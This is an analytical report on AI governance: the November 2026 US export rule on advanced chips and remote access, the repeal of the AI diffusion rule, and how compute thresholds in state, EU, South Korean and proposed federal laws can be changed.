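Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, went through the provisions that BIS removed. They include:

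- the worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips
- the caps on how much computing power most countries could buy
- the licence exceptions for close allies and for small orders
- the limits and conditions for approved data-centre companies
- category 4E091, the control on the weights of advanced closed models, along with the definition of "model weights" itself.

Repealing the weight control had no immediate effect on companies because BIS had never enforced it. But the repeal removed the only part of the control list written for model weights, five months after the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline.

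The repeal was partial. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept a licence exception that helps companies move chips between countries for manufacturing. It also kept the worldwide reach of the rule that applies US export law to advanced chips made abroad with American technology. TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips in Taiwan, so without that rule BIS would have had much less control over shipments that never pass through the United States. Morrison Foerster calls keeping these two provisions "a major development" because companies had been unsure since May 2025 which parts of the diffusion rule were still valid.

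### The limit on remote access

The most important addition covers renting access to chips. A seller now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows the data centre will give companies headquartered in Macau or the embargoed group, which includes China, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly likely, so a seller cannot protect itself by asking no questions.

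An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is equal to roughly 760 of them:

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760

With Nvidia's newer B200 it comes to about 330 chips. The Chinese subsidiary in the example wanted 10,000 H100s, about 13 times the limit.

The limit is low compared with the thresholds the government has used for AI models. With 16-bit numbers, 12,000,000 TPP is 12,000,000 / 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations per second. The 10^26 operations that triggered reporting under the 2023 executive order would take more than four years at that speed, and about ten years at the 40% efficiency of a real training run. At that efficiency, a model at the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations would take about a year. BIS set the limit well below what a company needs to train a leading model, presumably because customers could otherwise combine several modest rentals.

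Morrison Foerster's account shows that BIS considered this. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share work over a network as if they were one. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. Without fast connections between the sites, those chips would be of little use for training one large model, but they could run finished models for customers.

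The control still applies after the chips are sold. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit, whoever makes the change needs a licence. Data centres that were serving such customers before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau of Industry and Security will decide applications case by case.

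Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to suggest products or videos, are exempt because BIS does not consider them a comparable threat to national security. The exemption may be hard to enforce because the same chips can also train a language model, and a seller in California cannot easily check how chips in Johor are being used.

This changed BIS's policy, which had treated remote computing as outside its regulations since 2009. BIS still does not regulate renting itself. It regulates the sale of chips to data centres that rent them out, which is narrower but avoids directly contradicting its earlier opinions. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, but BIS acted without waiting for the Senate.

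### Five more countries and stricter checks on chip makers

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. It restored the earlier licence requirements for embargoed countries and other countries of concern, which the diffusion rule had merged into its worldwide requirement. A Malaysian-owned company could buy H100s without a licence before 2025 but now needs one, as does a Chinese-owned subsidiary in Malaysia.

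American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt from the licence requirement in the five countries if the exporter files reports, which Gayed says are due monthly from December 2026. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. A Malaysian company needs a licence to get chips for its own data centre, while an American competitor there does not. BIS can argue that American companies are easier to investigate and punish, but the five governments may well see the exemption as favouritism.

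The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS warned that it might act against countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them.

The last addition deals with the sort of problem McGuire had raised about TSMC. Chip manufacturers and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. BIS now accepts fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the chip's designer, or the designer's parent company, is in a place that now requires a licence.

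### How BIS made the rule, and why in November

BIS relied on the 2018 export-control act to skip public comment before the rule took effect (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Johnson attributes the omission to the "interim final" label, but the act would have allowed it under any label.

The public can comment on the new rule until 19 January 2027, which leaves BIS four weeks to consider the comments and make changes before existing data centres need licences. Morrison Foerster encourages its clients to comment on the 12,000,000 TPP limit and on how BIS adds up linked data centres. It also calls some of BIS's statements about past remote-access deals "contestable". A data-centre operator who rented chips to a Chinese company in 2025, relying on the 2009 and 2014 opinions, would have good reason to object if BIS now treated the rental as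 a violation.

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, disclosed that officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work and drafted the text. (The administration now uses "super intelligence" as its official term for AI.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said that, to the fellow's knowledge, this had never happened before (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). In an ordinary rulemaking, the disclosure might help a challenger argue that the agency had not used its own judgement, but the 2018 act makes that argument nearly worthless here.

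The immediate cause was a scandal. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Megaspeed rents out computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in South-East Asia, including Malaysia, and US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly blamed the Commerce Department for acting too late against Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

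Commerce disputed the charge of inaction. In a joint statement with the Justice Department, it said it had opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, the month Commerce stopped enforcing the diffusion rule. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June.

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. That is fair as to timing, but the administration had been working on a rule for months. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) reported that BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, for reasons that remain unclear. According to the government's list of planned regulations, the withdrawn rule would have rescinded "portions" of the diffusion rule and set up a simpler export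 framework. A formal repeal in March might have cleared up the confusion over Chinese subsidiaries two months before the guidance did.

By late August the plan had shifted towards restricting rented access to chips. *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) reported that new restrictions might extend to remote use, with more paperwork for cloud companies in South-East Asia. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* called the draft a "cut-down AI diffusion rule" that the administration might show to industry as early as September. The Megaspeed affair probably explains why the rule appeared in mid-November, and perhaps why the Treasury took charge of it, but not why the administration wanted a rule.

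### Deregulation, replacement or tightening

Gayed, who writes for investors and was recommending Nvidia's shares, sees the November rule as one of the largest deregulatory reversals in recent technology policy. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule for closing "dangerous export control loopholes". Parts of the rule support each view, because whether it loosened or tightened controls depends on what one compares it with.

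| Transaction | Diffusion rule as written | Practice in summer 2025 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s for a Polish company | Licence above a small yearly amount, within a national cap | No licence | No licence |
| H100s for a Malaysian-owned company | Same as Poland | No licence | Licence |
| H100s for a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia | Licence | Disputed | Licence |
| Renting chips to Chinese companies | No general limit | No general limit | Chip seller needs a licence above 12,000,000 TPP |
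| Sending the weights of the most advanced closed models to most countries | Licence, normally refused | No licence | No licence |

The result is much looser for most of the world than the diffusion rule as written. The rule set caps for some 120 countries, and most of them now face none. Its control on model weights and its strict security conditions for large foreign data centres are also gone.

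But companies never had to comply with most of the diffusion rule, so the rules before January 2025 are a fairer comparison. In November 2026, BIS kept the 2023 requirements, added five countries and restricted remote access for the first time. This left controls on chips going to third countries tighter than before January 2025, and much tighter than in the year from May 2025, when sellers could reasonably think that even Chinese-owned buyers abroad were exempt.

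The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had eased licensing policy for exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in January 2026, so the administration was not simply becoming stricter.

The whole sequence is best described as a replacement, because the administration gave up trying to ration computing power worldwide and chose a narrower control on China's access through other countries. Like the diffusion rule, the new rule addresses concerns about Chinese subsidiaries and foreign data centres. Gibson Dunn's lawyers had predicted in January 2025 that these concerns would outlast the change of government. The new rule drops the Biden administration's broader aim of slowing the spread of advanced AI. The replacement took 18 months, and for at least the first twelve the existing protection against Chinese subsidiaries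 was in doubt. BIS could have avoided this by repealing the diffusion rule in May 2025 and putting the 2023 requirement back in section 744.23.

Until the formal repeal on 19 November 2026, a new president could have told BIS to start enforcing the diffusion rule. Now BIS would have to issue a new rule, although it could republish the old text under the 2018 act and put it into force within days.

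The new limit is just as easy to change. BIS chose 12,000,000 TPP without a vote in Congress or prior public comment, and a later Commerce Secretary could raise it to 120,000,000 in the same way. Data centres could then rent the equivalent of 7,600 H100s to Chinese companies before their suppliers needed a licence.

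## AI laws passed since 2024 and who may change their thresholds

A president or Commerce Secretary can loosen any of the federal thresholds described so far without a vote in Congress. Since 2024, lawmakers in several US states and abroad have written compute thresholds into AI laws. In California, New York and Illinois, only the legislature can change the threshold, while the European Union and South Korea gave that power to the executive.

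The table also includes California's SB 1047, which never became law, because it would have let a state agency revise the number.

| Law | Compute threshold | Who may change it | In which direction | Must a legislature vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 10^26, plus a training cost above $100 million | A state agency, from 2027, but only the compute figure | Either | No |
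| California SB 53 | 10^26 | The legislature | Either | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | The legislature | Either | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | The legislature | Either | Yes |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The European Commission | Either | No, but Parliament or the Council can block a change |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26, set by decree | The president and cabinet | Either | No |

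None of these laws contains a statutory floor for its compute threshold. The three American states protect their thresholds only by requiring a legislative vote to change them.

### How California gave up an adjustable number

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. It would initially have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's 2023 order. From January 2027, the compute figure would have become "a quantity of computing power determined by the Government Operations Agency", according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. The law blog Inside Global Tech explained that the agency could not have changed the cost threshold, which the bill adjusted only for inflation.

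The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee first proposed amendments that would have let a new Frontier Model Division revise the definition. A later version, the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, required the agency to update the definition every year through regulations that needed separate approval. The bill also created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, appointed by the governor and the two chambers. A new governor could therefore have changed the definition without a vote in the legislature, but would have needed some cooperation from the board.

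SB 1047 combined an adjustable compute threshold with a fixed cost threshold of $100 million, and a model had to meet both. *Guide to SB 1047*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), pointed out that the compute test could therefore exempt models that met the cost test but never add models that failed it. If renting an Nvidia H100 costs $2 an hour and training achieves 40% of the chip's 16-bit speed, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, it would have added only models between 7 × 10^25 and 10^26, because smaller ones would have cost less than $100 million. Raising the threshold to 10^27 would have exempted every model between 10^26 and 10^27.

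Falling computing prices would have loosened the law further. At $1.40 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $98 million, below the bill's $100 million minimum, so the bill would not have covered it whatever compute threshold the agency chose. SB 1047 would have limited how strict the agency could be but not how lenient, whereas a statutory floor limits how lenient an agency can be.

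Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", and stressed the need for adaptability. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law about transparency, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53's threshold is less adaptable than SB 1047's, because only a new act can change it.

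California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than "10^26 integer or floating-point operations" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model must publish a basic report when releasing it and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework.

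California's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and send the legislature "recommendations about whether and how to update" them. If the legislature ignores the recommendations, the definitions stay the same. The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that fits the purposes of the state law. A weak federal definition could therefore influence the department's advice, but it could not change California's threshold by itself.

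An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust a definition by regulation. Lawmakers removed that power in response to opposition, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Opponents were presumably worried that an attorney general would widen the law, but the removal also prevents one from using that power to narrow it.

### New York and Illinois

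New York's RAISE Act shows that a governor can change a threshold even when the legislature must vote on it. The legislature's original version covered models that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill put broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", and she signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to change it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, more than nine months before the law was due to take effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

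The amended law copies California's definitions. It drops the cost test, so it also covers cheaper models, but it reserves the heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. Hochul could not have made these changes alone, but her power to veto the bill gave her leverage to ask for them.

Section 1429 of the Assembly's version of the amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lets an office within New York's financial regulator adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". Davis Wright Tremaine describes the regulator's authority under the law as "broad", but section 1429 does not mention the definitions, and the 10^26 threshold is one of the provisions that the office has to implement. A rule that replaced it with 10^27 would contradict the statute, and a court would very probably strike it down.

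Section 1429 lets the office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". A strict regulator could use this to ask developers for more information, and a later one could withdraw those added requirements, but the duties in the statute would remain. From 2028, the office must also report each year on any changes it recommends to the law.

Illinois gives its agency even less power. The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same 10^26 threshold and the same revenue test, but its main provisions contain no general rulemaking clause. The state's emergency management agency can prescribe forms and collect fees, and from 2029 it reports annually on "recommended updates to this Act, if any". *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the act as the third state law built on one regulatory template, with an independent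 audit as the most notable addition.

Three matching statutes are harder to undo than one. A developer that persuaded Illinois to raise its threshold to 10^27 would still have to comply in California and New York. But if the original threshold was badly chosen, all three legislatures would have to correct it.

The fixed threshold will also cover more models each year. Only a handful exceed 10^26 today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The revenue test will exempt many smaller developers from the heaviest duties, but legislators will still probably face growing pressure to raise the threshold, and the case for doing so will strengthen.

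### Loosening a state law without touching the number

A new state government can weaken these laws in other ways, most simply by no longer enforcing them. In California and Illinois, only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties for breaching the main duties. New York's attorney general has the same role, although the financial regulator can separately fine developers $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement. New York and Illinois expressly deny private citizens a right to sue over violations.

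Voters in all three states elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so a new governor cannot simply order the office to drop its cases. A new attorney general, however, could decide to bring no cases. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, by contrast, announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

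Officials could also count fewer of a developer's operations toward the threshold. The statutes include fine-tuning and "other material modifications" but do not mention, for instance, the computing used to generate artificial training data with another model. If a developer's total is 1.2 × 10^26 operations and a quarter of those were used to generate data, leaving them out reduces the total to 9 × 10^25, below the threshold. An agency's guidance on this would not bind a court, but it could still determine which companies think they have to comply.

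The three laws set stricter conditions for replacing state duties with federal ones. Each lets a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule or guidance document that state officials have approved. The federal standard must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. California's and New York's offices must withdraw their approval if the federal standard no longer meets that test, so if a new president weakened an approved federal rule, developers would have to follow the state's requirements again. In Illinois, the federal standard must also require independent audits.

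California's SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A federal agency could override a duty, without a vote in Congress or the state legislature, by signing a contract that forbids what the state requires, such as publishing certain test results. The word "strictly" should keep the exception narrow, since a contract that only made compliance inconvenient would not qualify.

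### The European Union's uneven protection

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, amend several parts of the law through "delegated acts". The Act forbids some of these amendments from weakening the law, but this restriction does not apply to changes to the compute threshold.

The EU AI Act limits how far the Commission can loosen the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Article 6 exempts some systems on the high-risk list that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. The Commission can change the conditions for that exemption, but under Article 6(8) its amendments "shall not decrease the overall level of protection" of health, safety and fundamental rights. Under Article 7(3), it can remove a use from the list only if the use no longer poses a significant risk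 and the removal does not lower the overall level of protection.

These clauses are a kind of statutory floor, though a vague one, because the word "overall" lets the Commission argue that a loss in one place is balanced by a gain in another. But a member state, the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can challenge a delegated act at the EU's Court of Justice without showing that it was injured. American challengers have struggled to find a plaintiff who can show injury in this kind of case.

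Article 51 of the EU AI Act sets the compute threshold. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art". It gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments and has no clause about the level of protection.

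A new Commission could easily use that wording to justify an increase. The most advanced models need far more computing power than they did when the EU adopted the Act in 2024, so a threshold meant to single them out should arguably rise. Raising it to 10^26 would remove the presumption for models such as the largest version of Llama 3.1, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The Commission could still choose to designate such a model individually if it judged the model capable enough.

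If the language of Article 6(8) also applied to Article 51(3), the Commission would have to explain why people would be just as safe with fewer models covered. It might be able to do this for models that the public had used for years without causing harm. It would have much more trouble justifying a higher threshold meant only to help European developers.

Parliament and the Council can each block a delegated act by objecting within three months, a period either can extend by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, not just of those voting. The Council needs at least 72% of member states (20 of the 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The burden is on opponents, because the act takes effect without a vote if nobody organises against it.

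The Commission does not appear to have used its power to change the threshold. Its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models kept the figure of 10^25 operations. They also introduced a lower figure, 10^23, as an indication that a model is general-purpose and so subject to the Act's basic duties for such models. Because the lower figure appears only in guidance, a later Commission could raise it without a delegated act, and Parliament and the Council would have no formal chance to object.

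### South Korea's presidential decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves its compute threshold to be set by presidential decree. Article 32 requires companies to identify and reduce risks throughout the life of an AI system if its training compute exceeds that threshold. The National Assembly passed the act in December 2024, while President Yoon Suk Yeol was suspended from office. No threshold had been set when his successor, Lee Jae-myung, took office in June 2025, and Lee's government wrote the decree.

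The decree took effect with the act on 22 January 2026 and set the threshold at 10^26 operations. It also set conditions about how advanced and how risky a system is, so a system can exceed the number and still be exempt from the duty. A later government could tighten or loosen those conditions as well as the number. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines under the act, which resembles the American practice of leaving a rule in force without enforcing it.

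To raise the threshold, a new Korean president would have to publish a draft for comment, normally for at least 40 days, and take it through the cabinet. The National Assembly receives new decrees and can tell the government that one goes beyond the statute, but it cannot veto them. The act sets no upper limit on the threshold. Among the thresholds now in law, Korea's is the easiest for a new government to loosen alone. The EU's is the next easiest, since the Commission can change it unless there is a large enough objection.

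### Federal attempts to override the state laws

A new governor cannot change the American state thresholds alone, but Congress could override all three at once. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. Preemption requires a statute or an agency rule made under authority from Congress, so a president cannot do it by order alone.

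Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes several ways the Trump administration has put pressure on state AI laws. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge these laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

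In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a proposed policy statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is preempted to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The group has the stronger argument about the statement itself, because a policy statement is only guidance. The FTC could still persuade a court that an existing federal statute overrides a state law, but the court would be applying that statute, not the policy statement.

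Political and legal pressure can lead a state to weaken its AI law even without a court ruling against it. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker version in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued but before any court had ruled. That law did not depend on a compute threshold, and the legislature voted on the change. But a state that fears a lawsuit or the loss of federal money may raise its threshold voluntarily, and no rule about who can change it would prevent that.

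By 29 November 2026 none of these efforts had produced a statute. The leading bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One of the bill's two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, now wants "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves her chances.

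Under Trahan's approach, California's 10^26 threshold could stay in force even if a federal agency raised the federal threshold to 10^27, provided the state law still counted as more protective. If Congress instead preempted the state laws entirely and let an agency set the national threshold, a new president's appointees could again loosen it without a vote in Congress.

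## Bills in Congress to stop the executive loosening AI limits on its own, 2025 to 2026

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into a final rule on 15 January 2026, without taking public comments. BIS had previously refused licences for such chips by default. It now reviews applications case by case for chips that have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and meet a limit on memory speed. The H200's TPP is about 15,800.

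BIS changed how it decides licence applications for exports to China but left the threshold for needing a licence unchanged. This loosens a control just as effectively as raising the threshold would.

Members of both parties have responded with bills that would write limits on chips or models into statute. None had become law by 5 December 2026, though congressional leaders had agreed to include one, the AI OVERWATCH Act, in the annual defence bill. Unlike the state AI laws, the two main chip bills contain a statutory floor, at least for a while.

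| Bill | Limit in the text | How the executive could loosen it | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE Chips Act (S. 3374) | No licences for China and other adversaries from 4,800 TPP | Change the number after 30 months, with an interagency vote and a briefing to Congress | Not in the defence package |
| AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875), June 2026 text | No licences from 21,000 TPP, or from 4,800 for new chips; notice to Congress for other advanced chips | Change the numbers 24 months after sending Congress a strategy, with an interagency vote and consultation | A version cleared for the defence package |
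| Krishnamoorthi bill (H.R. 5022) | No shipments to China from 2,400 TPP | Get Congress to approve each shipment | Not in the defence package |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Testing of models above 10^26 operations | Get Congress to approve a new definition | Not enacted |

### The SAFE Chips Act and its 30-month freeze

Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the SAFE Chips Act on 4 December 2025, a few days before Trump's announcement about the H200. *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2025) presented the bill as a way to turn the administration's "current limits" into law. Those limits changed within a week, so the bill, which was meant to preserve Trump's policy, would have reversed it.

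The *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would make the Commerce Secretary require a licence for advanced chips and then "deny any application for such a license". The ban would start at 4,800 TPP, or lower for chips with high performance for their area. It would also cover chips whose memory or links to other chips exceed set speeds. Those speed limits seem to have been chosen to fall just above Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that Trump had already allowed into China. The H20's memory moves about 4,000 gigabytes per second, and the bill's limit is 4,100.

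The bill would close two gaps that caused trouble under the diffusion rule or could cause it later. The ban depends on the buyer's ultimate parent company, so a Chinese-owned firm in Malaysia could not buy the chips even if BIS changed its own regulations. The bill also locks in the TPP formula as it stood the day before enactment, so BIS could not loosen the limit by redefining the unit. It excludes only chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, and it contains no waiver.

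The bill sets no end date for the duty to deny, although the sponsors' summary describes a denial period of "not less than 30 months". After 30 months, the Secretary could change the technical parameters that define an advanced chip if a majority of the End-User Review Committee, a group of officials from several departments, approved. The Secretary would also have to brief two congressional committees 30 days beforehand on why the change served the national interest and how it would affect Chinese AI companies and China's military. The change would then need only a notice in the *Federal Register*.

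A Secretary could use that power to raise the threshold from 4,800 to 50,000. The ban would remain in the statute but would cover almost nothing on sale today. The interagency vote might stop a Secretary who acted alone, but the committee's members work for departments whose heads the president appoints and can dismiss.

The length of the freeze matters more. If Congress had passed the bill in December 2026, the 30-month freeze would have lasted until June 2029, binding Trump for the rest of his term and his successor for about five months.

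### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 18 December 2025, as the administration was moving to approve H200 licences. The original version, U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), would let Commerce approve sales after a temporary freeze, but only if it sent each application to one committee in each chamber at least 30 days before granting the licence. Commerce would also have to certify that the buyer did not support China's military or intelligence services, that American customers would not go short of chips, and that the sale would not erode the American lead in total computing power. Congress could use the 30 days to pass a joint resolution blocking the licence. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reported that the bill's memory limit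 was low enough to include the H20.

The committee approved a stricter version on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. According to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026), that version already had two tiers, with notice to Congress for chips like the H200 and an outright ban for better ones. In June, Mast filed a similar text as an amendment to the defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

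In the June text, the ban begins at 21,000 TPP, the upper limit that BIS set in January for case-by-case review. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the ban covers it. For any data-centre chip first marketed after 1 January 2026, the ban begins at 4,800. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit just under an earlier American limit, and this provision would stop it from designing a new chip to fit just under 21,000. As the H200 ages and Nvidia stops making it, 4,800 would become the effective limit.

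The text would also cancel every existing licence for these chips and freeze new ones until 14 days after the administration sends Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". BIS could not change either tier's numbers until 24 months after that date.

The bill's weakness is that the administration controls when the freeze ends. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy and does not let Congress reject a poor one. If officials sent the strategy a week after enactment, the freeze would be over in three weeks. If they never sent it, the freeze and the numbers would stay in place indefinitely, and a later president could start the countdown to its end by submitting a strategy.

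After the 24 months, BIS could change a number if doing so would have "no adverse impact on the national security of the United States". It would need a majority on an interagency committee, an updated strategy and 30 days' consultation with Congress, but the bill gives Congress no special procedure for blocking the change. Congress would therefore have a stronger check on a single licence for 500 H200s, which would get a formal review and a possible blocking resolution, than on a new definition that released every H200 from review, which would get only consultation.

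The bill would also exempt "trusted" American companies from some licence requirements when they install chips that they own and control in countries that are not embargoed. To qualify, a company would have to keep at least half its computing power in the United States, as the diffusion rule had also required, and pass annual audits. Because this exemption would also be in statute, a later government that wanted tighter controls on American data centres abroad could make it harder to qualify but could not abolish the exemption without Congress.

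### Bills that require Congress to approve

Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi's H.R. 5022, from August 2025, would block shipments of advanced chips to China by default. According to congress.wiki's summary, Commerce would have to clear each shipment after a security review, and Congress would then have to pass a joint resolution allowing it. The text published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025) makes exceptions for humanitarian uses, American diplomatic buildings in China, and chips going back to China after repair.

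Requiring Congress to pass a resolution for each chip sale to China would amount to a ban. BIS expected its January rule to bring in about 100 extra licence applications a year, and Congress will not pass that many resolutions. Requiring its approval makes more sense for a threshold that changes every few years than for individual sales.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require developers to put models trained with more than 10^26 operations through an Energy Department testing programme before deploying them. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of a covered model, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it. This is the only bill described here that protects a threshold for training compute. If the same condition had applied to the 2023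 executive order's threshold, a new Commerce Secretary could not have raised it to 10^28 without Congress's approval.

### How many votes it takes to keep a limit

Congress once had an easier way to control the executive. Many statutes let one or both chambers cancel an agency's particular use of a power the statute had given it, without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ended this "legislative veto" in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and the immigration service let him remain, but the House then voted to overturn that decision. The Court held that Congress can change someone's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president.

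Supporters of AI OVERWATCH, such as the lobbying group FDD Action (2026), say that it borrows the review process Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. That is roughly right, but the process is weaker than it was in 1976. Until the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *Chadha*, majorities in the two chambers could stop an arms sale without the president's agreement. Congress rewrote the law in 1986 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

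Suppose that the president wants to allow a sale or raise a threshold, and that every member votes. The table compares what opponents need in order to keep the old limit.

| | Congress may block the change | Congress must approve the change |
|---|---|---|
| House | 290 of 435 votes | 218 votes against, or no vote |
| Senate | 67 of 100 votes | 51 votes against, or no vote |
| Do opponents need both chambers? | Yes | No, either one is enough |
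| If Congress does nothing | The limit loosens | The limit stays |

Under a blocking procedure, a president can loosen a limit with the support of 146 representatives or 34 senators. Under an approval procedure, he needs a majority in each chamber. Unless the statute provides a fast track, he would usually need 60 votes in the Senate, because 41 senators can prevent a vote on most measures. A committee chairman can also keep the limit in place by never scheduling a hearing.

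The 30-day window makes blocking harder still. Congress must *enact* the resolution within the 30 days, and the president can hold a bill for ten days, not counting Sundays, before vetoing it, which can take as many as 12 calendar days. Committees and both chambers would have to finish within about 17 days of receiving the notice, then hold two override votes almost immediately. Congress could still pass an ordinary law later, but the chips might already be in China by then.

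Mast's original bill gave these resolutions priority in both chambers. His June text drops that priority, so the leaders of either chamber could let the 30 days run out without a vote. To allow for the summer recess, the June text makes Commerce give 60 days' notice of licences it submits between 10 July and 7 September. But a resolution still counts only if it is enacted in the first 30 days, which looks like a drafting mistake.

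Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval against arms sales, according to Khawam, and none has blocked a sale. Congress passed three in 2019 against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

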